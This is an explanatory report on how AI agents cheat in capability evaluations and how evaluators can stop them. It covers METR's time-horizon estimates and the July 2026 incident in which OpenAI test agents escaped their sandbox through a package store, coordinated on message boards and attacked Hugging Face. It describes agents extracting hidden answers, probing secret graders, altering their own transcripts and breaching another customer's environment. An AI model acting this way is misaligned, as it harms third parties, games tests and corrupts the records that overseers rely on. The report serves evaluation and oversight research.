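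CAISI also recommends scoring with checks the model doesn't know about, such as extra unit tests with different values. These work like a small held-out set within a task, since code written only to pass the visible tests will probably fail the hidden ones. Evaluators should also enforce their rules, or a model that follows the rules will score lower than one that breaks them.

Benchmark documents should specify what access a model gets. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it discovered the difference only by reading their published transcripts. Access can affect results substantially. When the testing company Scale AI blocked a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%, according to CAISI's *Background*.

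### An estimate that depends on how cheating counts

Cheating made little difference to the scores on BrowseComp and SWE-bench, but it can largely determine a result that depends on a few hard tasks. The research organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it does not give the rate. In one task the model used its interim submissions to get information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

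| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The estimates are so unstable because the suite has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

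Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator drops those four tasks. Each choice can mislead. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. If the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, dropping the tasks removes some of the hardest ones. Dropping tasks left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

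Counting cheating as failure can make a model seem less capable than it is. Opus 4.6 answered eight of the 11 flagged BrowseComp questions correctly after Anthropic blocked the leaks. On a dangerous-capability test, a model that could have done the task honestly would score too low. Closing the loophole and rerunning the task avoids this problem, though it costs more when tasks are long.

METR did not consider any of its three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. It says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

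### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could install software through a package store that OpenAI hosted. They exploited the store to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

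For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

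Within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had worked out from public material how to produce the flag for any of their tasks, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had also read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. METR infers from the agents' written reasoning that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to the search for solutions online, but also describes agents that continued the attack days after they had found the correct flag.

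OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI reports that the attack didn't improve the score, but that was luck, since the answer key was no longer secret. The agents wrongly believed there was a second check, which discouraged them from using the flags but also gave them a reason to target the scorer. An evaluator who keeps a grader secret should therefore expect a capable agent to try to learn how the grader works.

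Impossible tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The impossible tasks in ExploitGym were accidental, unlike those in ImpossibleBench, and the agents rarely gave up on them.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the runs. In late May, according to OpenAI, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity took down the package store. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which also erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day. Hugging Face disclosed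 the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

OpenAI has since sealed off the research model's weights. It is also building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring models' reasoning.

### Secrecy while the test is running

None of these incidents depended on the model having trained on the test, so canary strings would not have prevented them. Even a test written after the model's release is vulnerable if the model can reach the answers while taking it. The evaluator therefore has to keep secret test material from the model as well as from the developer.

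Network access is the most obvious weakness. A list of blocked sites covers only known leaks, and Anthropic had to extend its list after finding new ones. A list of permitted sites is safer, but a model can still get out through a permitted service. In CAISI's review, o3 used a package manager to obtain a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix, and in July the package store was OpenAI's weak point. If the test allows it, the evaluator can install the necessary packages in advance and then disconnect the machine.

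CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution accidentally left in a configuration file. Disconnecting the machine does not help when the answer is already on it, and a secure enclave, which keeps the developer from reading the test, would not prevent this kind of mistake either. The evaluator should keep answers and scoring code on a separate machine and make sure that nobody can calculate the answers from public material. The evaluator should also limit what the scorer returns, since GPT-5.6 Sol learned about hidden tests through its interim submissions.

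One run can also leak information to another. OpenAI found that agents often began by leaving a note or file in an outside system as a memory aid, which other agents then discovered. During the July incident, an agent broke into a test environment run by another company's customer to look for a solution that an earlier agent might have left there. It found nothing useful, but other runs could have left something. Rotating the questions between tests doesn't stop agents from sharing answers within one test. Sharing also means that their results are not independent, so a thousand runs provide less evidence than a thousand independent ones would. An evaluator can reduce this risk by giving each run its own copy of every service and erasing it afterwards.

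Transcripts need protection for the same reason. METR examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that in at least 96 of them (about 7%), an agent had made the record show a different action from the one it took. The examples METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Evaluators should record actions from outside the environment that the agent controls. They also need to review transcripts while the agents are working, because some ExploitGym runs lasted for days and a review at the end would have come too late for Hugging Face.

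### Missing rates and undetected cases

Case reports show that models can do these things, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. We can't calculate a rate from these incidents without knowing how many runs they came from. METR's 7% figure for altered transcripts has a similar limitation, because OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the message board or the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never joined the board, and those agents may have behaved quite differently.

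Systematic tests give better rates, but the definition of cheating affects the result. The UK AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks. All five tried to cheat, GPT-5.4 at a rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute's definition, which CyberScoop quotes, covers any out-of-scope or forbidden action a model takes as a shortcut to its goal. CAISI's rates of 0.1% to 4.8% cover only runs in which cheating succeeded, so comparing the two sets of figures can't show whether newer models cheat more.

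Undetected cheating is harder to estimate. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, AI reviewers caught 42–65% of the cheating on complex software tasks. If CAISI's reviewers missed the same share on CVE-Bench, the true cheating rate would be between 7% and 11%. They may have done better, because they had information about the intended solutions. An evaluator can measure its reviewers' miss rate by mixing in transcripts known to contain cheating and counting how many the reviewers miss.

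In the Hugging Face investigation, METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts that included that model's own runs. The reviewing agents made errors that METR did not notice for some time, and they often took the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR found no sign that they lied, but it is not confident that it would have noticed. A second reviewing model from a different developer would provide some protection, if OpenAI were willing to share the transcripts with a competitor's system.

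The published cases also depend on companies' willingness to disclose them. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's incident report, though METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also says it considered whether its report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

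Even a fall in reported cheating would be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. To distinguish that from a real improvement, an evaluator would need to measure how much cheating its reviewers miss for each new model.
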